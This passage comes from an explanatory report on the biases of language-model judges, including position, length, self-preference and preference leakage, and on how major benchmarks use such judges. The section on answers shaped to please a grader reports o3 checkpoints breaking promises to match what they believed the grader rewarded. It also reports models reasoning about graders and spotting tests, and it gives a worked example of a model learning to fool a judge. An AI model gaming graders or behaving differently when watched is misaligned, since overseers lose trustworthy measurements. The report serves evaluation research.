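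Random variation doesn't fully explain these reversals, because most judges gave their usual verdict at least 85% of the time when they saw the same prompt repeatedly. The direction of the bias also depended on the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored neither position on MT-Bench but leaned toward the second answer on the software tasks, so an evaluator can't assume that a bias measured on one task applies to others.

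Shi and colleagues found that judges were less consistent when two models were close in quality. Part of this pattern comes from measuring quality by win rates based on the same verdicts, with each inconsistent pair counted as half a win for each model. A judge that reverses itself on half of the pairs can therefore only produce win rates between 25% and 75%, however unequal the models are. The conclusion is still plausible because GPT-4 was much less consistent on the nearly identical answers in the earlier test, although the two studies used different prompts.

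On average, newer judges change their verdicts less often when the order of the two answers is swapped. Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges this way in 2026. The median judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of the harder JudgeBench pairs. GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 13% to 38%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

A judge can have almost no overall bias toward either position and still often change its verdict when the two answers are swapped. If it picks the first answer regardless of content in 10% of pairs and the second in another 10%, the two biases cancel out overall, but 20% of its verdicts depend on the order.

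Claude Haiku 4.5's position bias varied between tests. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that each position won between about 46% and 54% of the time. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on SummEval, the set of graded summaries, and found 908 pairs where its verdict depended on the order. In 794 of these, it chose whichever summary came second, and in only one did it choose whichever came first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 order-dependent pairs on the same test.

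Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. They had four models write summaries of similar length for 200 Guardian science articles, then had four judges choose between pairs of summaries, with no ties allowed. Depending on the judge and the prompt layout, the judge reversed its choice on 24% to 53% of the pairs, compared with 50% for a judge choosing at random.

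The researchers also moved the article, putting it either before the summaries, next to the first one, or after them, next to the second. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored whichever summary was next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, favored the first summary when the article came before the summaries and the second when it came after. An apparent preference for the first or last answer can therefore be a side effect of the prompt's layout.

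### Swapping the answers

The usual remedy for position bias is to show the judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Suppose model A has the better answer on 60% of questions and model B on the other 40%. On 30% of the pairs, the judge picks whichever answer comes first, and on the rest it picks the better one. If A always comes first, it wins $30 + 0.7 \times 60 = 72\%$ of the time. Under the two-order rule, A wins 42%, B wins 28%, and the remaining 30% are ties.

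The rule removes A's advantage because an answer gets no credit for winning from only one position. But it leaves nearly a third of the comparisons without a winner, and the evaluator can't tell whether a given tie is between equally good answers or the judge missed a difference. If each tie counts as half a win, A's win rate is 57%, which understates its lead. Leaving out ties gives the correct 60% here, but only because the example assumes that the bias affects all pairs equally. If the bias mostly affects close pairs, leaving out ties exaggerates the better model's lead.

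Showing each pair once in a random order also gives A an average of 57%, with half as many calls, but the evaluator can't tell which verdicts depended on the order.

Another approach is to estimate the advantage of a position and subtract it. *DIAL* (2026) builds on a version of the Bradley-Terry model that includes the order of the answers. In its simplest form, if model $i$'s answer comes first,

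$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(b_i - b_j + c))}$$

where $c$ is the advantage of going first, much like home advantage in sport. This uses all the verdicts instead of turning some of them into ties. However, a single $c$ assumes that the advantage is the same for every question, and the studies above found that it changes with the task and the layout.

Evaluators can also try to make the judge more consistent. Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency on the nearly identical answers from 65% to 77.5% by adding three worked examples to the prompt. The examples made each call four times as expensive, and they weren't sure whether the examples introduced new biases. Training a model specifically to grade isn't enough either. Zhu and colleagues found that JudgeLM still favored the first answer.

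Zarei and colleagues let their judges answer "Equal" and had them assess each criterion before choosing. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between the two answer orders by 44% to 65% in all eight settings. Some of that improvement may come from judges declining to choose, because answering "Equal" both times counts as consistent. The researchers note that they measured consistency, not agreement with people.

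Grading one answer at a time prevents a judge from favoring an answer because of its position, but the order of other things in the prompt can still sway the judge. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found that judges tended to choose scores in particular positions in the list of options. When a judge graded several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also changed the scores. Averaging over a few random orders reduced the error for most judges, but agreement with people improved mainly for judges that had been strongly biased.

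### Length

To test whether judges reward padding, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained numbered lists. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then inserted the reworded list before the original, so a list of five points became a list of ten that made every point twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of 23 cases (91.3%), while GPT-4 preferred it in 2 (8.7%). All three correctly called a tie when the two answers were identical.

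The padded answers are clearly no better, so every preference for one is a mistake. But with only 23 answers, GPT-4's true error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%, and few chatbots pad their answers so crudely.

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues tested a more realistic way to get longer answers. They told models either to be as concise as possible while giving all necessary information, or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows the resulting win rates against GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers, before and after correcting for length.

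| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Ordinary | Ordinary, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |

Before the correction, one sentence in the prompt could raise GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against itself from 50% to 64%. Claude 2.1, otherwise level with the older GPT-4, could also score well ahead of it just by adding detail.

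### How the length-controlled win rate works

The correction estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. It starts by fitting a regression, a formula that predicts the judge's preferences from other information. For model $m$ and question $x$, the formula is

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta_x}{\sigma}\right) + \psi_m \gamma_x\right)$$

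The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The first term, $\theta_m$, is the model's general strength relative to the baseline. The second is the effect of length, where $\Delta_x$ is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's and $\sigma$ is the typical size of such differences. The tanh function levels off, so the hundredth extra sentence matters much less than the first. The third term adjusts for the question's difficulty.

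After fitting the formula to the judge's preferences, the program sets the length term to zero and recalculates the probability of a win for each question. Suppose the first and third terms add to −0.4 for a question, $\phi_m$ is 1.2, and the model's answer is longer by $\sigma$. The length term is $1.2 \times \tanh(1) \approx 0.914$, so the predicted probability of a win is $\text{logistic}(0.514)$, or 63%. Without the length term, it is $\text{logistic}(-0.4)$, or 40%. The length-controlled win rate is the average of these corrected probabilities over all 805 questions.

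Dubois and colleagues limited how large the length effect could become to prevent a new way of cheating. Without the limit, a developer could truncate answers to the questions a model did badly on, and the regression would attribute the losses to length and add the points back.

The correction raised the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote fairly short answers, by 20 places on the leaderboard. The models that fell furthest were open models trained on preference ratings, which suggests that some of them had learned to exploit the judge's bias toward longer answers.

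### Is a longer answer sometimes better?

The main objection to the correction is that an answer's extra length may come from a necessary step, a warning or another example. The regression uses only the number of characters, so it can't distinguish such content from padding and may unfairly lower a thorough model's score. For instance, GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers still scored 41.9% after the correction, which could mean that the correction was too weak or that the short answers left out something useful.

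People tend to prefer longer answers too. For this reason, AlpacaEval originally did not correct for length, but it added a correction after developers exploited the preference more than human voters were thought likely to allow. Some preference for length belongs in a score meant to predict human votes, but none belongs in a measure of correctness, for which a pairwise comparison of general quality is the wrong test anyway.

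The length-controlled win rate can still be manipulated. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), researchers moved one model's rate from 23% to 29% just by asking it for answers of different lengths. They argue that many questions have no obvious right length for an answer, and that stating a limit in the question is fairer.

Zarei and colleagues controlled the length of their news summaries. At first, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, with an average gap of 13 to 14 words between winner and loser. They then set a target of 10% of the article's length. A program counted the words and sent each summary back for revision until it was close enough to the target. The average gap fell to about one word, and the longer summary won 57% of the time.

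One extra word seems unlikely to persuade a judge, so the remaining advantage may have another cause, such as a better summarizer that writes slightly more. This could also explain part of the original 74%. A longer summary has room for more facts, so this experiment separates length from content less cleanly than the padded lists do.

Norman and colleagues suggest that length bias has become much less of a concern. For all 21 of their judges, the correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict was below 0.011, whereas Zarei and colleagues found about 0.25 before they controlled length. Both results are unlikely to hold for judges in general, and the lower figure looks doubtful. Even if each judge saw all 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons in both orders, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.014. It is suspicious that all 21 values are below that, including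 those for older judges such as GPT-4o mini. The calculation may have combined the two orders in a way that cancelled out the effect of length. Norman and colleagues also warn against applying the result to other prompts or tasks.

### Self-preference

In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did. For Claude-v1, the difference was about 25%. But both judges also favored some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favor itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they couldn't tell whether the models showed self-preference.

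How often a judge picks its own answers doesn't by itself show whether it is biased toward them. If a strong model's answers are better than a weak model's 90% of the time, a fair judge should pick them 90% of the time, even if the judge is the strong model. Researchers therefore need a way to establish which answer is better without relying on that judge.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used math, factual and coding questions with answers that a program could check. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. On math, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer in 55% of all comparisons. When only one of the two answers was right and Qwen chose its own, its answer was the right one about 97% of the time.

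However, when Qwen's answer was wrong and the other model's was right, Qwen still chose its own 86% of the time. This is consistent with the earlier figure because Qwen's answer was usually the right one. Across the judges, stronger models made fewer mistakes but were more likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong. Reasoning at length before the verdict reduced this tendency.

Even the 86% may not reflect a preference for Qwen's own work. Suppose a judge answers 12 to a problem whose correct answer is 15, then prefers its own 12 to another model's 15. It may be favoring itself, or it may find the problem too hard to grade. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separate these explanations in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a third model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge prefers that answer to the correct one just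 as often, self-preference isn't the cause.

When this control was applied to data from four earlier studies, only 51% of their findings remained statistically significant. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaEval questions, where a majority of three other models decided which answer was worse.

| Judge | Average probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
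|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest model chose its own worse answers most often (first column), but this is not evidence of self-preference, because it was close to guessing and chose other models' worse answers just as often. The largest model had the clearest self-preference, even though it chose its own worse answers least often. Judges that are better overall may therefore need more checking for this bias.

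The control also has a limitation. Two wrong answers can be wrong in different ways, and a judge may prefer its own because it still rates the reasoning as sound, even if it doesn't recognize the answer as its own. The reason for the preference hardly matters for a benchmark, since the judge's own model gets undeserved points either way.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that judges favor text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. A model's own answers are usually predictable to it, so apparent self-preference may be a more general preference for familiar writing. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used outside models to decide which answers were better, and found that the style of the answers and the judge's later training also affected the bias.

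Rubrics reduce judges' bias toward their own answers but don't remove it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a small Gemma model overestimated its own score by nearly 11 points on HealthBench, a medical test graded with rubrics. Gemma judges also tended to overrate other Gemma models, while Llama judges showed no strong preference for themselves or other Llama models. The bias was relatively low on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify.

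The simplest remedy is to use a judge whose developer made none of the candidate models. This is difficult for a leaderboard that includes every major developer, and it doesn't help if a candidate was trained on the judge's answers.

### Models trained on the judge's answers

Developers often train a new model on answers written by an existing one. ExpertLLaMA, for example, was trained on GPT-3.5's answers and then graded by GPT-4, which is from the same family as GPT-3.5. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge favors models trained on its own answers or those of a related model.

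Researchers had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained separate student copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each teacher's answers, and had the teachers judge comparisons between the students. If GPT-4o's student is better than Gemini's, both teachers should give it a high win rate. If each teacher rates its own student more highly than the other teacher does, quality can't explain the difference.

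The preference leakage score measures this gap for a pair of teachers, $i$ and $j$:

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - \bar{W}_i}{\bar{W}_i} + \frac{W_{jj} - \bar{W}_j}{\bar{W}_j}\right)$$

Here $W_{ii}$ is the win rate that teacher $i$ gives its own student, and $\bar{W}_i$ is the average of the win rates that the two teachers give that student. With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers and Mistral as the student, the average score on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval was 23.6%. If the two students were equally good, each would win about 62% of the comparisons judged by its own teacher and 38% of those judged by the other.

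The score was 16.4% for the pair Llama and Gemini but almost exactly zero for GPT-4o and Llama, and the Qwen students showed the same pattern. A score of zero doesn't prove that a judge is fair, because GPT-4o and Llama could like the same style and overrate each other's students as much as their own. Comparing the two judges would then not reveal the bias.

Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers.

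| Relationship to the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model in the same series | 8.9% |
| A model from a different series in the same family | 2.8% |

The second row is probably the most worrying for evaluators. The candidate in that row was not trained on the judge's answers, only on those of a model that had learned from them, yet the bias was nearly as strong. Leakage increased with the share of machine-written answers in the training data, and there was no safe threshold. Leakage was much lower (5.2%) when the teachers chose between answers for the student to learn from instead of writing them.

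The judges did about as well as guessing, or worse, at identifying their own students' answers. But a small classifier could tell which of the three teachers a student had learned from 82% of the time, so the answers did contain traces of the teacher. Another model then rewrote the answers to help identify those traces. For GPT-4o and Gemini, removing the distinctive style lowered the bias score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting lowered it to 9.8%. Much of the bias therefore comes from style and formatting, although some remained after each change.

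They also tested remedies on comparisons that people had already judged, measuring how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favored a related student than wrongly favored its opponent. This gap was 17.8 points at first, and changing the prompt or paraphrasing the answers didn't reduce it. Having GPT-4 reason before giving its verdict lowered it slightly, to 15.6. Adjusting the judge's scores using a separate set of examples lowered it to 7.3, but an evaluator must first know or suspect that the two models are related. Developers rarely publish enough about their training data for outsiders to tell.

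### Tone, formatting and confidence

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) cites evidence that judges favor an authoritative tone and fluent writing even when neither is related to correctness. Yagubyan describes similar findings about formatting, including the number of bullet points. These features are hard to separate from quality, since a clear layout can make an answer more useful and an expert may have good reason to sound confident.

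To test whether a judge favors confident-sounding answers, researchers can start with comparisons it gets right, then make the wrong answer sound more confident without changing its claims. If the judge switches to the wrong answer, a lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the reason. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* likewise counts only cases that the judge originally got right, to avoid counting ordinary grading errors as bias.

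Evaluators can use a regression to control for formatting, as they can for length, or ask the judge specific factual questions instead of which answer is better overall. But a regression can correct only for features that someone has thought to measure. Judges have also given high scores to answers with no real content, so a high score alone doesn't prove that a model did the task.

### Answers shaped to please a grader

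Most of these biases matter more now that developers use graders in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries many responses and learns to produce those that score well. The model can improve its score by doing the task better or by learning to trigger the grader's biases, which it might otherwise do only by accident.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) found that a model can increasingly learn the second lesson. The study used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during one capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. If the grader rewards what the developer wants, a high score doesn't show which lesson a model has learned, so the researchers made the model believe that what the grader rewarded differed from what the developer wanted.

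Researchers trained two copies of each version of the model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
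|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behavior depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted, and it often made this choice explicit in its written reasoning. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions also tended to side more with the grader on matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use, although the trend was stronger on some tests. These were unreleased versions without safety training, so we can't infer from the percentages how the public o3 would behave.

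The same problem applies to language-model judges, though the graders in this experiment weren't necessarily language models. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a judge accepts all of its correct answers and 10% of its wrong ones. The model scores 64%. The developer then trains it against a similar judge, and it learns to write wrong answers that the original judge accepts 40% of the time. It now scores 76%, although it still answers only 60% of questions correctly. An earlier check of the judge against human graders wouldn't reveal this, because it used answers written before the training.

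Using a different judge for evaluation than for training helps only if the two have different weaknesses. If both favor long, confident answers, both will overrate a model that learned to write them. Having people check the judge on answers from the newly trained model, and including questions that a program can mark, is safer. If the judge's score rises during training but the scores from these checks don't, the model has probably learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

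Some models also reason about graders when no one has mentioned one. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned about what a hypothetical grader might check and adjusted their answers to suit it. In one of their own examples, GPT-5.5 identified the experiment as a test and chose the style that users were supposed to prefer. A model that behaves well because it expects a grade may behave differently when it doesn't, and a more accurate judge can't fix that.

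## How do large capability evaluations use judges?

Large evaluations vary widely in how much they leave to the judge. In some, the judge only has to recognize that 0.5 and 1/2 are the same answer, while in others it has to decide which of two business reports is better. The more the test's designers settle in advance, the less the score depends on the judge's own knowledge and taste.

### Matching a short answer to a key

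Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), described in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2026), consists of 2,500 very hard academic questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest need a short, exact answer. The organizers banned open-ended questions, but they still needed a judge because candidates can write the same answer in several ways. OpenAI's o3-mini checks whether each response matches the reference answer, allowing for differences such as a decimal instead of a fraction.

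The main score is accuracy. Candidates also output a confidence level with each answer, and a second score, the calibration error, measures how far their confidence is from their accuracy. If a candidate's confidence is 90% for a group of answers and 40% of them are right, the error for that group is 50 points. Both scores depend on the judge's verdicts. GPT-4o had an accuracy of 2.7% and a calibration error of 89%, and GPT-5 later reached 25.3% and 50%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported an accuracy of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

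Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the leaderboard run by one of the test's two organizers, warns that a different judge or prompt could change the verdict in borderline cases, such as when it is unclear how precise a number has to be. The top model scores 54.8%, plus or minus 1.94 points. Having only 2,500 questions would by itself produce almost exactly that margin, so the margin doesn't seem to account for the judge's mistakes. These are probably few, since the judge has the answer key. In the physics benchmarks described earlier, faulty questions and answer keys caused far more apparent errors than language-model judges did.

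HLE-Diamond is a cleaned-up version of HLE with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and combines the results in an Intelligence Index, grades it with the official judge prompt but uses GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in the company's test in October 2026.

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions. Its judge receives the question, the reference answer and the candidate's answer, and grades the candidate's answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". The third grade lets evaluators distinguish a model that declines to answer from one that answers incorrectly.

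AA-Omniscience, a newer test by Artificial Analysis, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics and adds a grade for partial answers. GPT-5.6 Luna is again the judge. One of the test's scores adds points for correct answers, subtracts points for false ones, and gives no points for declining to answer.

The judge therefore has to decide what counts as declining, and a reference answer doesn't help with that. Suppose a right answer scores plus one, a wrong answer minus one and a declined question zero. A model that gets 500 questions right, gets 300 wrong and declines 200 has a net score of 200. If the judge counts 50 of the wrong answers as declined because they were hedged ("possibly 1912, but I'm not sure"), the net score rises to 250, although the accuracy stays the same.

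### Checking an expert's rubric

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) has 5,000 health conversations, with criteria written by 262 physicians. GPT-4.1 judges the candidate's reply to each conversation against one criterion at a time, and a program combines the verdicts using the rubric formula described earlier. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with those of physicians on a subset of the criteria. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another.

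Artificial Analysis still uses GPT-4.1 to judge HealthBench, although it has moved several other tests to newer judges. It uses GPT-5.4 to judge HealthBench Professional, which has 525 conversations. It adjusts both scores for length, which makes sense because a longer reply has more chances to mention something on the grading rubric.

The AI Productivity Index (APEX) tests models on work in investment banking, management consulting, law and primary care medicine. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with 400 private tasks. Each task has a prompt, source documents and, on average, about 15 criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro marks each criterion as pass or fail. A model's score on a task is the percentage of criteria it meets, averaged over eight attempts.

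The criteria can be very specific. One banking task asks for the returns on the purchase of a European heating and air-conditioning wholesaler. Each of its ten criteria gives a number and an acceptable range. For example, the investors' annual return in one scenario should be 29.79%, and the judge may accept anything from 29.49% to 30.09%. The judge only has to match ten short answers to a key. The criteria aren't independent tests of ability, though, because one early mistake in the calculation can make several answers wrong.

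The first version of APEX used a panel of judges. Bencheck and colleagues replaced it with Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, which they say is faster and more transparent and "maintains high quality". They give no figure for agreement with experts to support the claim about quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded its own answers and those of two other Gemini models. GPT-5 came first with 67.0%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 64.3% and Grok 4 and o3 with 63.5% each. There is no direct evidence that the judge favored Gemini 3 Pro, but a bias of one point would be enough to explain its second place.

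The eight attempts don't help to check the judge. A model's score on the same task typically varied by about 9 points between attempts, but each attempt was a new answer with new verdicts, so the variation could come from the candidate, the judge or both. Grading the same answer several times would show how much of it comes from the judge.

GDP.pdf, a test from the data company Surge AI, has 100 tasks based on long professional documents. In Artificial Analysis' version, the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, receives the task, the answer and one criterion, but not the document or the candidate's name. Its grades therefore depend on the expert who wrote the criterion having read the document correctly, and it can't detect an invented detail that no criterion covers.

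The headline score counts an attempt only if it meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2% in September 2026. A judge's mistakes affect this score much more than they would affect an average. With about 13 criteria per task, a judge that wrongly failed 2% of the criteria would give a perfect answer 98% on average, but would pass it on every criterion only about 77% of the time.

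### Comparing finished work

GDPval, OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations, relies much more on the grader's judgement. A task might ask for a spreadsheet or a slide presentation, and the grader has to decide which of two finished versions is better. In the main results, the professionals mentioned earlier did the grading, and a model's score was the share of comparisons with human work that it won or tied. OpenAI's automated grader only supplemented their judgement.

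In GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis uses language-model judges instead of people. Candidate models work on 220 of the tasks in an isolated computer environment with web access. A judge then compares two candidates' files without knowing which models produced them. The agreement between OpenAI's automated grader and its experts doesn't validate this version, because the judges are different and compare two models' work instead of a model's work with a person's.

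To turn the verdicts into ratings, Artificial Analysis uses the Crowd-BT model, a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for unreliable graders. If $p_{ij}$ is the Bradley-Terry probability that model $i$ beats model $j$, then in its usual form

$$P(\text{judge picks } i \text{ over } j) = \eta\, p_{ij} + (1 - \eta)(1 - p_{ij})$$

Here $\eta$ is the probability that the judge picks the right winner. If A should win 75% of the time and $\eta$ is 0.9, the judge will pick A in $0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 70\%$ of comparisons. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model would put A's lead at 147 Elo points, but Crowd-BT recovers the true lead of 191. The correction works only for random mistakes. If judges consistently prefer A's formatting, Crowd-BT counts that preference as evidence of A's strength.

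GDPval-AA has a panel of three judges, but a program picks one of them for each comparison. Other tests by the same company use panels differently.

| How the test uses its panel | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A program picks one judge | GDPval-AA | Pass or fail, depending on the judge |
| The majority decides | MLCR-AA, a science test | Pass |
| The score is the share of judges who pass it | Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work | 0.67 |

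Picking one judge requires a third as many judgments as asking all three and gives the same result as the third method on average, but each verdict is noisier. The description "graded by a panel of three" is therefore incomplete without an explanation of how the panel was used.

AA-Briefcase, which now has a large weight in the Intelligence Index, combines comparisons with rubrics. Its 91 tasks come from simulated business projects with thousands of source files. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro divide the rubric criteria among them, and the same judge grades a given criterion for every candidate. Dividing the criteria spreads out any self-preference but doesn't remove it. If each judge slightly favored its own developer's models, those three developers would each benefit on about a third of the criteria, and other companies wouldn't benefit on any.

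The rubric judges receive the finished files but not the sources. Under their prompt, they must check that citations are "present, specific, and well-formed", and must not fail an answer because they can't open the source. This is fair to candidates that cite real sources, but an invented citation in the right format could pass.

### Grading research and code

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Checking these projects is a big job, so the researchers worked with the papers' authors to break them into 8,316 small requirements, arranged in one tree per paper. The judge, o3-mini, looks at the agent's code and output and decides whether each requirement at the end of a branch is met. A program then takes weighted averages up the tree to get the final score.

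Starace and colleagues tested the judge on submissions that people had graded and reported an F1 score of 0.83. F1 combines the share of the judge's acceptances that were correct with the share of truly met requirements that it accepted. This score is good enough for comparing agents whose results are far apart, but it still allows many wrong verdicts. The best agent in the original study scored 21%.

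FrontierCode 2.0, a 2026 test from Cognition, uses programs for part of the grading. It tests whether an agent can make a change to a real open-source project that the project's maintainers would accept. In Artificial Analysis' version, hidden tests check how the code behaves, and GPT-6 Luna grades it against a rubric. An attempt scores zero if it fails any essential check or if a scanner finds that the agent looked up the solution. Otherwise, the score is a weighted average of the rubric's criteria.

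As described earlier, judges are bad at working out what code will do just by reading it, so the tests check that instead. The judge can then assess qualities that are hard to test, such as whether the change fits the rest of the project. However, if the judge wrongly marks an essential criterion as unmet, the agent fails the whole task, so verdicts on essential criteria are the most worth checking by hand.

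### When models also write the test

In all these evaluations, people wrote the tasks, the answers or the criteria. Majurski and Matuszek leave almost all of this work to models, and a person only has to choose some documents, such as a textbook or a set of company manuals.

1. It converts the documents to plain text and splits them into sections.
2. A language model reads each section and lists topics that would make good, difficult questions.
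3. For each topic, the same model writes a question, the correct answer and an explanation of why the answer is right. The explanation is there only to discourage mistakes.
4. The candidate models answer the questions without seeing the documents.
5. For open-ended questions, Inspect's built-in judge compares each answer with the generated one. The score is the share of answers it accepts.

The approach relies on giving the question-writing model and the judge information that the tested model lacks. The question-writing model sees the source page and the judge sees a reference answer, so neither needs to know the subject. The tested model has to answer from memory, which is harder.

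To validate the method, Majurski and Matuszek used 12 datasets of human-written questions about passages. They generated new questions from the same passages and checked whether the two sets of questions ranked 13 models in the same order. The main version mixed questions written by five models.

| Comparison with the human-written test | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between model rankings, mixed question writers | 0.91 | 0.61 |
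| Correlation between accuracies, mixed question writers | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Ranking correlation, questions by Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Ranking correlation, questions by GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Ranking correlation, questions by Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The ranking correlation is much lower for open-ended questions than for multiple-choice ones, but the gap depends heavily on which model wrote the questions. With Gemma 3 27B as the writer, the open-ended correlation was almost as high as the multiple-choice one. With three of the 13 writers, including Llama 3.2 3B, it was higher. A bad judge may explain part of the gap, since multiple-choice questions don't need a judge, but it can't explain all of it, because the grading procedure was the same for every writer.

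The questions also differed between the formats because Majurski and Matuszek used separate prompts to get more varied open-ended questions. Some question writers included so much detail that the question became too easy, and this problem was worse in the open-ended version. When nearly every model answers nearly every question correctly, the ranking depends on small accidents.

Chance could matter too, because there were only 13 models. The 95% confidence interval around 0.91 runs from about 0.7 to 0.97, and the one around 0.61 runs from about 0.1 to 0.87. The correlation between accuracies hardly fell, although it partly reflects which datasets were hard for all the models.

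A judge can make this kind of correlation look stronger. It apparently graded the answers to the human-written open-ended questions too, so if it favored one model's style, that model would rise in both rankings. Human graders would have to regrade a sample of the same answers to find out how much the judge contributes to the correlation.

Majurski and Matuszek's main text doesn't name the judge model, and Inspect by default has each candidate grade its own answers. If they left that setting unchanged, a model that grades leniently would have received a higher score. This might affect one of their main findings. On questions about two recent documents, Gemma 3 models were average at multiple choice, but the two larger ones beat every other model on open-ended questions. They may be better at free text, but they would show the same pattern if they graded their own answers leniently.

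In a separate experiment, Majurski and Matuszek used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, to write questions from textbooks in six subjects, and checked 20 from each by hand. Of the 120 question-answer pairs, 111 were completely correct, and the textbook fully supported 104. The error rate was 7.5%, with a confidence interval of about 4% to 14%. As with any faulty answer key, these errors matter most when the candidates are strong.

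One of the nine failures shows that the reviewers' standard was strict. The question asked about the protective layer on stainless steel, and the generated answer was chromium oxide. The reviewers marked this wrong because the textbook says only that the chromium forms "an oxide layer". But the layer is in fact chromium oxide, so a candidate who gave that answer would be factually correct. A more serious fault is that the question asks what "the text" says, and the candidates don't have the text.

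### When the judge changes

The table compares some of these evaluations. The last column is the number of separate verdicts needed to test one model, including repeated attempts.

| Evaluation | Judge | What the judge decides | Verdicts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | GPT-5.6 Luna | Does the answer match the key? | 1,000 |
| AA-Omniscience | GPT-5.6 Luna | Is it right, partly right, wrong or a refusal? | 3,000 |
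| GDP.pdf | GPT-5.6 Luna | Does it meet this criterion? | 6,375 |
| PaperBench | o3-mini | Does the project meet this requirement? | 8,316 |
| APEX, extended version | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Does it meet this criterion? | about 47,400 |

Three of the five judges are now the same model. On 6 August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Luna would replace GPT-4o as the judge for HLE, Gemini 3 Flash for AA-Omniscience, and Qwen3 235B for a test of long documents. The company chose it for its "strong agreement with human judgment" but gave no figure for this agreement in the announcement. The switch changed most models' scores on the Intelligence Index by less than a point, and the largest increase was 2.7 points.

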